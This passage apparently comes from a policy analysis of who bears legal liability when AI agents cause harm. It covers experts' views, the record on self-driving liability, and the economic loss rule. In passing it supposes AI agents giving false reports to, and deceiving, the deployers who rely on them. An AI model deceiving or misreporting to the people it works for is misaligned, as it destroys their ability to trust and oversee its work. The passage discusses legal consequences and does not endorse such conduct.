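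Critics doubt that existing law goes far enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for harm their models contribute to, or whether users share that responsibility. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody would be liable, according to Stanciuc. His warning concerns crimes that require intent, so it applies less to contract and negligence claims.

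Experience with earlier software gives the critics some support. Haykel points out that makers of self-driving systems escaped liability in most cases. A jury did not find Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash until August 2025. Courts may take even longer to develop rules for false reports, because many of the disputes will go to private arbitration.

Bessent's principle that creators are liable for what they build does not match the law the administration wants to rely on when the deployer is the one deceived. The economic loss rule usually protects the developer, and the contract cap limits the operator's liability. Taken literally, the principle would impose strict liability, which is closer to Trahan's draft than to current law.
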